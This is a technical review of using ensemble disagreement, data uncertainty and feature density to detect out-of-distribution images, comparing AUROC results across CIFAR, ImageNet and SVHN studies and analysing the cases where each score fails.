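An image that produces no large raw scores has high energy, which marks it as unfamiliar. Energy averaged over the members had the best mean results in the study, with an AUROC of 0.902 and an FPR95 of 43%. It was not the best score on every set. On the similar ImageNet classes, for example, its AUROC was 0.776, below the 0.797 for total uncertainty. Averaged energy doesn't measure disagreement, so for photographs like these a developer could build a better detector without computing knowledge uncertainty.

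### Images on which every member is confident

The ranking reverses when the ensemble members are confident and wrong. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, knowledge uncertainty did best on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar photographs selected because a trained ResNet classified them with high confidence. This selection removes the doubt within each member that total and data uncertainty rely on, so only disagreement between members can be used to detect the images.

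Mukhoti and colleagues found the same ranking with ensembles of three networks trained on ImageNet:

| Network design | One network's entropy | Total | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.507 | 0.512 | 0.555 |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.580 |
| VGG-16 | 0.505 | 0.519 | 0.566 |

Knowledge uncertainty was the best ensemble score for all three designs, but its AUROC was still close to chance. For the two ResNet designs, a single network did better, at 0.594 and 0.632, using a score based on how unusual the image's internal features were. ImageNet-O was much easier to detect in Xia and Bouganis's tests, where total uncertainty reached 0.792 with in-domain images from only 200 classes. The difficulty of an OOD set therefore depends on the in-domain data, and an AUROC means little unless that data is named.

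Xia and Bouganis point to a similar effect in machine translation. Translation models sometimes confidently copy an unfamiliar sentence into the output instead of translating it. Measures of disagreement between models detected these failures, presumably because the models differ in when and how strongly they copy. If every model copied the same sentence with the same confidence, their disagreement would be zero.

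These exceptions suggest that knowledge uncertainty can be useful in practice even where it has the lower AUROC. Total uncertainty catches the images on which members are unsure, and a separate threshold on knowledge uncertainty can catch some of those on which members confidently predict different classes. The second threshold adds false alarms, so a developer should check that the extra detections justify them.

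### Recent comparisons

#### Different measures of disagreement

The December 2025 comparison by Hofman and colleagues tested three measures of knowledge uncertainty, based on log loss (mutual information), Brier loss and zero-one loss. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and sampled 10,000 test images from each dataset. The results for their five-member ensembles, averaged over three runs, were:

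| OOD set | Log loss | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

Mutual information performed best on every set, though only slightly better than the Brier version. The zero-one version did much worse because it doesn't account for differences in confidence, so an unfamiliar image that all the networks classify as a frog gets the same score of zero as a clear photograph of a frog.

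The gap between mutual information and the Brier version was sometimes far larger when the in-domain data were ImageNet. Using dropout on one pretrained network, Hofman and colleagues detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.969 for mutual information and 0.580 for the Brier version. They suggest that log loss does well because it penalizes overconfidence. Another possible reason is that squared differences become tiny when members spread their probability over many classes. The Brier version is 0.016 for the unfamiliar insect above and 0.307 for the familiar dog, while mutual information is 0.322 for the insect and 0.355 for the dog. Both measures wrongly rank the insect below the dog, but the gap is much larger for the Brier version.

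Hofman and colleagues didn't test total or data uncertainty as detectors, so their result can't show that a developer should prefer disagreement to either. They also warn that AUROC depends on the kind of unfamiliar image as well as the quality of the score, and that mutual information might not perform best on other kinds.

#### Knowledge against data uncertainty

The September 2026 experiments by Christensen and colleagues compared networks of different sizes, using images from classes left out of training as the OOD images. Data uncertainty often detected these images better than knowledge uncertainty did. They call this a sign that the two estimates are entangled, because they expected knowledge uncertainty to be more informative about unfamiliar images.

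Entanglement isn't the only possible cause. Trucks were among the classes left out of CIFAR-10, and members trained without them can all split their predictions between car and aeroplane in much the same way. As with the unfamiliar insect, data uncertainty would then be the better detector, because the networks' predictions are similar and appropriately uncertain. This also makes leaving out classes a demanding test, since the missing classes share colours, backgrounds and shapes with the ones that remain.

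*Position* cites three other studies, including the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which estimates of data uncertainty detected OOD images better than estimates of knowledge uncertainty did. Together with the ImageNet results, these studies are strong evidence that knowledge uncertainty should not be the default way to detect unfamiliar photographs.

### One pair of datasets, two results

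Published results seem to conflict for a common test pair, CIFAR-10 photographs and the house numbers in SVHN (Street View House Numbers). Mukhoti and colleagues detected the house numbers with an AUROC of 0.972 using the knowledge uncertainty of five networks. In 2026, *Position* also used five networks and reported that house numbers did not have systematically higher knowledge uncertainty than CIFAR-10 photographs.

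The 2026 test set contained 80% CIFAR-10 photographs and 20% house numbers. House numbers became more common as total uncertainty rose, but many familiar photographs also had high total uncertainty, so rejecting the most uncertain images would have removed many valid ones. Average knowledge uncertainty rose steadily with data uncertainty. At a given level of data uncertainty, average knowledge uncertainty fell as the share of house numbers in the test set grew. This implies that house numbers had, on average, less knowledge uncertainty than familiar photographs with the same data uncertainty.

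#### Accuracy on the familiar images

The most obvious difference between the studies is the quality of their networks. Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide-ResNet-28-10 networks for 350 passes through the data, and the ensemble classified 96.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The networks in *Position* were simple convolutional networks trained for 50 passes on 80% of the training images, without the random crops and flips that usually improve accuracy, and they reached about 68% accuracy.

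Members that are wrong on a third of the familiar photographs probably contradict each other on many of them. The house numbers then have to stand out against a high level of disagreement instead of a level near zero. The other designs in Mukhoti and colleagues' study support this explanation. Each ensemble had five members, and all the AUROCs are for CIFAR-10 against house numbers:

| Network design | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Total | Knowledge |
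|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.6% | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| DenseNet-121 | 96.2% | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| ResNet-110 | 96.2% | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| VGG-16 | 94.9% | 0.928 | 0.910 |

The AUROC of knowledge uncertainty fell as accuracy fell, although the designs differ in other ways that could also matter. Hofman and colleagues' ResNet-18 ensembles had an AUROC of 0.872, so the result for this pair can vary a lot even between fairly standard networks.

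A harder training task had a larger effect. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained the same five designs on CIFAR-100, the ensembles were between 78% and 83% accurate, and their knowledge uncertainty detected the same house numbers with AUROCs of only 0.721 to 0.884. The Wide-ResNets' AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.770. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so accuracy may not be the only cause, but the drop shows that a high score on house numbers depends heavily on how well the members have learned the familiar images.

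#### What each study measured

The studies also judged the scores differently. Mukhoti and colleagues calculated an AUROC, averaged over 25 runs, while *Position* relied on plots of the scores. Scores with an AUROC of, say, 0.70 could appear to show no systematic difference in a plot where two large groups of points overlap. The two findings are therefore compatible if the 2026 ensemble detected unfamiliar inputs poorly rather than not at all.

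The 2026 experiment did rank images by uncertainty, removing the most uncertain first and measuring accuracy on the rest. Removing images by knowledge uncertainty gave the worst results, and data uncertainty did better. But in a test set of 1,000 images, networks with 68% accuracy would misclassify about 256 of the 800 familiar photographs, and all 200 house numbers would count as errors. More than half of the errors therefore came from familiar images, so the ranking mostly tests abstention rather than detection of unfamiliar images, and knowledge uncertainty isn't the ideal score for abstention.

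The 2026 result is still a useful warning for developers whose classifiers are far from 96% accurate, as many are on difficult data. A well-trained ensemble's high AUROC on CIFAR-10 is no reason to expect the same from theirs. The easiest check is whether knowledge uncertainty is close to zero on their in-domain test images, which they can measure before collecting any OOD images. If the members disagree on much of this familiar data, better or more training is likely to improve detection more than a different measure of disagreement.

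## Inputs that break the pattern

Even a well-trained ensemble gives some inputs the wrong kind of score. When test results don't match the expected pattern, the developer has to find out which inputs caused the mismatch, because different inputs need different remedies. The table shows four such inputs, with scores in nats, for the three-member ensemble that classifies the digits 7, 1 and 2.

| Input | Members' predictions | Total | Data | Knowledge | What it looks like |
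|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letter I | Each gives 0.96 to 1 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0 | A clear digit |
| Shoe | Each gives 1/3 to every digit | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0 | An ambiguous digit |
| Scrawl | Each gives (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0 | An unfamiliar image, if the alarm uses total uncertainty |
| Barred 7 | Two give 0.96 to 7, one gives 0.96 to 2 | 0.726 | 0.196 | 0.531 | An unfamiliar image |

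Each ensemble member gives an uncertain prediction for the shoe in the second row, as it does for many unfamiliar ImageNet photographs, so a threshold on total uncertainty flags it. The other three inputs need closer examination.

### Unfamiliar but agreed on

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently give it one of the two labels. For example, if pointed shapes at the top of the picture count towards "cat", every ensemble member could confidently label the aeroplane "cat" because of its tail fin, since they all learned from the same animals. Training doesn't reward detecting wings, because wings don't help tell cats from dogs. Cleaning up the training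 data would not help, because pointed ears are a sound cue rather than a shortcut.

The linear model that Young analysed has the same weakness. Members trained on the single example (1, 0) also agree exactly on (10, 0), which is ten times as far from the origin, because the two inputs differ only along a direction that training has fixed.

Li and colleagues produced such errors with real networks. They trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. It confidently classified the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on the dogs overlapped entirely with its confidence on real trucks. Another network, trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, reached 95% accuracy, but its internal features for dogs almost exactly matched those for cats. A score based on distance from the training features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537.

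Every score that Li and colleagues computed from the class outputs of larger networks, trained on ImageNet, did about as well as chance on the "Striped" class of Textures, a collection of photographs of surfaces. This may be because some ImageNet classes, such as zebras, have stripes. Across 14 networks and three out-of-distribution sets, a threshold on the highest class probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

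These tests used single networks, so they don't show that separately trained members would make the same mistakes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found shared mistakes in an early ensemble trained on MNIST digits and tested on letters. The members agreed on the letter I and on some Js, which resemble a handwritten 1, and disagreed on letters unlike any digit. Their agreement on the I is hard to fault, since the same pen stroke can be either character.

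All three uncertainties are as low as for a clear digit, so no threshold on any of them helps. Averaging over an OOD set can also hide the failure. Textures has 47 classes of equal size, so if 46 of them had an AUROC of 0.90 and the stripes had 0.50, the overall AUROC would still be 0.89. The first check is therefore to compute the AUROC for each unfamiliar class separately.

The next check is whether the networks' features distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both groups, which a real detector could not do. If even this classifier can't separate them, no score computed from the same features will do much better. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the classifier's error was still over 5% for a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data. If the linear classifier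 succeeds where knowledge uncertainty fails, the features are adequate and the problem is either the members' agreement or the score.

D'Angelo and Henning suggest a check that needs no unfamiliar images, which is to generate inputs on which the members agree and compare them with the training data. If many of the generated inputs look nothing like the training data, the ensemble will also agree on unfamiliar inputs. They did this in two dimensions, and it would be much harder with photographs.

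An ensemble can be right to agree on an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues point out that a shift from handwritten to typed characters leaves the right label unchanged, so an ensemble trained on handwriting that agrees that a typed 7 is a 7 has generalised well. Before counting agreement as a failure, a developer should check whether one of the classes is the right answer.

Ensemble agreement can also be unwarranted for an input that has a right answer. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* compared nearly unanimous ensembles with a Gaussian process for graphs. On a traffic dataset, the Gaussian process had much more knowledge uncertainty and a better log loss. Comparing an ensemble with a second type of model is therefore useful when the ensemble agrees on almost everything.

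### Familiar but flagged

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, although each has only one official label. A photograph of a laptop on a desk could correctly be labeled as either. Li and colleagues used annotations in which people had marked every valid label, and found that networks were much less certain about pictures with more than one. The networks' uncertainty scores separated these pictures from the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A threshold set to catch the unfamiliar images would therefore also reject a large share of these ordinary ones.

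The scores came from single networks, which can't distinguish ambiguity from disagreement. An ensemble should do better. If every member splits its probability evenly between the desk and the laptop, a detector based on knowledge uncertainty would not flag the picture.

The ambiguous and unfamiliar images may still be hard to separate by knowledge uncertainty, for two reasons. First, ImageNet training gives each picture a single label, which encourages confident predictions. If some members confidently predict the laptop and others the desk, much of the total uncertainty becomes knowledge uncertainty, as it did for the dog that could be either of two breeds. Second, the unfamiliar images may leave each member unsure, in which case their knowledge uncertainty is low, like that of ambiguous images whose members agree.

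To diagnose this case, a developer can ask several people to list every valid label for a sample of the flagged images, then add up the averaged probability on those labels. If 95% of it falls on "desk" and "laptop", the picture is familiar and the score reflects its ambiguity. If most of it falls on labels that nobody accepted, the cause is something else. The developer should also report the AUROC separately for in-domain images with one valid label and for those with several.

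### Familiar but disputed

A 7 with a bar through it is in-domain, but ensemble members trained on only a few barred 7s may disagree on it as they do on a shoe. The test digit with the most disagreement in D'Angelo and Henning's experiments had far more knowledge uncertainty than the clothing picture with the least, and may be an example of this.

*Synaptic Sampling of Neural Networks (2023)* trained networks on MNIST with most examples of some digits withheld, and repeated the test on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, average entropy was higher for the classes with fewer examples. Entropy includes both knowledge uncertainty and data uncertainty, so the result doesn't show how much of the uncertainty is disagreement.

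The problem affects whole classes when the training data are long-tailed, with a few common classes (the head) and many rare ones (the tail). According to Feng and Ge (2025), in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*, such data make OOD inputs harder to detect because networks confuse them with both head and tail classes. The confusion with tail classes is the same problem as with the barred 7. The confusion with head classes probably arises because networks tend to predict common labels when they lack other evidence. Feng and Ge's method, which treats the two groups separately in training, improved both detection and accuracy.

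The rarer an input is in the training data, the more data it takes to reduce knowledge uncertainty about it. In Young's problem with the hidden switch, knowledge uncertainty at input B never falls below 0.368 nats if no training data come from B. If one training example in 10,000 comes from B, expected knowledge uncertainty there is still at least 0.092 nats after about 7,800 examples, but it eventually approaches zero.

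To use this difference as a check, the developer labels a few dozen of the disputed inputs, retrains the ensemble and scores similar inputs that it has not trained on. Disagreement on barred 7s should drop sharply. Shoes fail the check at the labelling step, because none of the ten digits applies. Plotting knowledge uncertainty against the number of training examples per class takes less work and will show a long tail of rare classes, but not a rare style within a common class.

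### What happens with unlimited data

Li and colleagues have a more general objection, which would apply even to an ensemble that sampled the posterior perfectly. As in-domain data accumulate, the posterior shrinks towards a single parameter setting. With unlimited data, all the members would be identical and knowledge uncertainty would be zero for every input, so zero knowledge uncertainty doesn't show that an input is in-domain. For example, a classifier trained on unlimited pictures of cats and dogs would have no knowledge uncertainty about a picture of an aeroplane.

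They illustrated this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They kept its features fixed, trained a new last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to get a distribution over that layer's weights. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and performance got worse, approaching that of a single network.

The score in this experiment was the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. Once the sampled layers agree, the averaged prediction matches the single network's, so this score had to converge to the single network's score. The experiment confirms that the posterior contracts, but it doesn't test how well knowledge uncertainty ranks the inputs.

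A calculation for two classes suggests that the ranking can survive. With fixed features and many training examples $n$, the raw score for an input varies between sampled last layers with a variance of about $v/n$, where $v$ is larger for inputs whose features are unusual. If $p$ is the predicted probability of one class, then

$$\text{knowledge} \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,v}{2n}.$$

An ambiguous familiar input with $p = 0.5$ and $v = 4$ has a knowledge uncertainty of 0.005 nats with $n = 100$ examples and 0.00005 nats with $n = 10{,}000$. An unfamiliar input with $p = 0.5$ and $v = 40$ has 0.05 and 0.0005 nats. Both values approach zero as $n$ grows, but the unfamiliar input scores ten times as high at any finite $n$, so the AUROC need not fall. However, a fixed threshold would miss the unfamiliar input once $n$ is large enough.

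The factor $p(1-p)$ matters more in practice. If the classifier gives the aeroplane a 99.9% probability of being a cat, $v$ has to be about 250 times as large as it is for an image that could be a cat or a dog before the aeroplane scores higher. This is true for both small and large training sets.

The posterior also does not always shrink to a point. It does so only if in-domain data determine every parameter that affects the predictions. This is plausible for one small layer on fixed features, but it is false in Young's hidden-switch problem, where labels from A carry no information about B. Young therefore divides knowledge uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind would remove and a part that only data from elsewhere would remove. In another of Young's constructions, more in-domain data raises the correct knowledge uncertainty at an unseen input.

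Large networks seem closer to Young's problem than to a three-class last layer, because many settings of their weights fit the same data. Fellaji and Pennerath's large networks also detected house numbers better after training on more images, which is evidence against the claim that more data makes detection worse.

Li and colleagues' argument refutes disagreement as a definition of OOD, because whether an input comes from another distribution depends on its source, while the members' predictions concern only its label. D'Angelo and Henning made the same point in 2021 with a two-hypothesis example. The argument still allows disagreement to be used as a sign that the training data leave the label open. High knowledge uncertainty is a reason to look for missing evidence or a badly trained member, but low knowledge uncertainty does not prove that an input is familiar.

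Disagreement has a mixed record as a practical detector of unfamiliar inputs. In the ImageNet benchmark in *probly (2026)*, the knowledge uncertainty of a deep ensemble of ResNet-50s clearly beat the single-model baseline, averaged over three runs. Xia and Bouganis found the opposite with the same network design, so developers can't count on the advantage.

### Measuring familiarity directly

An alternative to using disagreement to find inputs unlike the training data is to measure directly how unlike they are. Disagreement already does this in one special case. D'Angelo and Henning show that in a Gaussian process with the RBF kernel, knowledge uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density of the training data around the input. Ordinary networks lack this property, so the density has to be calculated separately.

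Estimating the density of raw images is very hard. Mukhoti and colleagues estimate it for a network's internal features instead, in a method called Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU):

1. Train one classifier in the usual way, with the constraints described below.
2. Run the training images through it and record the output of its last convolutional layer, a list of numbers $z$ for each image.
3. For each class $y$, calculate the mean and covariance of these lists and fit a normal distribution $q(z \mid y)$.
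4. For a new image, add up the classes' densities, weighted by how common each class is: $q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\,q(z \mid y)$.
5. If $q(z)$ is low, treat the image as unfamiliar. Otherwise, use the entropy of the class probabilities to decide whether it is ambiguous.

The last step keeps the two tasks separate because density doesn't distinguish a scrawl from a clear 7 if both are common in training. The normal distributions can also be used to compute class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues prove that a single model of this kind generally can't be the best at both density and classification. In their example with 4% label noise, the model assigned no data uncertainty to an ambiguous point.

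#### Why the feature space needs constraints

The method fails if the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, an effect called feature collapse. Li and colleagues' dogs with the features of cats are an extreme example. To prevent it, distances between images should roughly carry over to distances between their features. If $d_I$ is the distance between two inputs and $d_F$ the distance between their features, the condition is

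$$K_L\, d_I(x_1,x_2) \le d_F\big(f(x_1),f(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d_I(x_1,x_2),$$

for some positive constants $K_L$ and $K_U$. The lower limit keeps different inputs apart. The upper limit stops tiny changes to an image from moving its features a long way, which would harm accuracy on new images.

Mukhoti and colleagues encourage this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. With both, a ResNet-18 trained on Dirty-MNIST assigned non-overlapping densities to clothing and digits. The densities overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, which had neither.

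The table compares the density from one network with the knowledge uncertainty of an ensemble of the same design. The ensembles had five members, except for ImageNet, where they had three.

| Training data and design | OOD set | Density, one network | Knowledge, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | House numbers | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
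| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.911 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | House numbers | 0.875 | 0.770 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-O | 0.594 | 0.555 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet-O | 0.517 | 0.566 |

The density matched or beat the ensemble in every row except the last, using a fraction of the compute. The last row is VGG-16, the design without residual connections.

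Density should help with photographs that have several valid labels, because desks and laptops are common in the training data. It probably won't help with the barred 7, which has low density because it is rare. For the aeroplane, the result depends on whether the features differ. Spectral normalisation makes that more likely, but training still does little to encourage features that the task doesn't need.

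#### Domain uncertainty as a third category

*Position* wants uncertainty about the input to be a category of its own, alongside data and knowledge uncertainty. It calls this domain uncertainty and represents it by $p(x \mid \mathcal{D})$, the probability density of the input $x$ given the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Multiplying it by the ordinary prediction gives a joint distribution:

$$p(x, y \mid \mathcal{D}) = p(x \mid \mathcal{D})\; p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}).$$

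The second factor assumes that the input is valid, and the first measures how plausible that assumption is.

The idea of a third category dates from 2018, when Malinin and Gales introduced distributional uncertainty. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection (2022)* credits them with it and notes that it is hard to separate from knowledge uncertainty. Malinin and Gales inferred it from the spread of predictions over the labels, but domain uncertainty doesn't involve the labels, so it can be detected even when ensemble members agree on an aeroplane.

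To estimate the possible gain, *Position* reused its mixture of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers and removed the images with the worst scores first. Predictions on the remaining images were much more accurate when the score was the highest class probability multiplied by the true input density than when it was any of the ordinary uncertainty scores. No detector has access to the true density, so this result is an upper limit on what an estimate could achieve. *Position* acknowledges that learning the density of complex data is very difficult, and that a low value of the joint distribution doesn't by itself show which kind of uncertainty caused it.

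### What density leaves out

Li and colleagues object that an input's density under the training distribution also does not determine whether it came from another source. Deciding that requires the ratio of its density under the other source to its density under the training distribution.

In the simplest example, in-domain inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs come from the same distribution shifted to mean 2. Scoring inputs by the correct in-domain density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the in-domain mean far below zero detects OOD inputs better, because it gives larger numbers lower density. Its AUROC is 0.921, the highest possible.

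That only works because the OOD inputs lie on the expected side. If their mean were −2, the wrong model would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the correct density would still have 0.855. So density isn't the ideal score, but it is a sensible default when you don't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

The same thing happened with real features. Li and colleagues fitted normal distributions to the features of an ImageNet ResNet-50, then replaced the fitted covariance with a generic one in steps. With each step, the distributions described ImageNet images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better.

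Density also depends on the features used to represent the data, so the choice of features determines which inputs count as unfamiliar. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has the same density everywhere, but its square is densest near 0. The ratio of two densities doesn't change under such a transformation. Li and colleagues give an example with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the training images are dogs, half are cats, and a model learns the frequency of every breed, each dog breed has a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so dogs look a hundred times less familiar. A model that learned only the categories "dog" and "cat" would be better for detecting other animals.

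A classifier can learn the ratio itself if it has examples from the other source, for instance through an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure on a broad set of outside images improved detection on most of the OOD sets, but lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on shifted images that still belonged to the ten classes.
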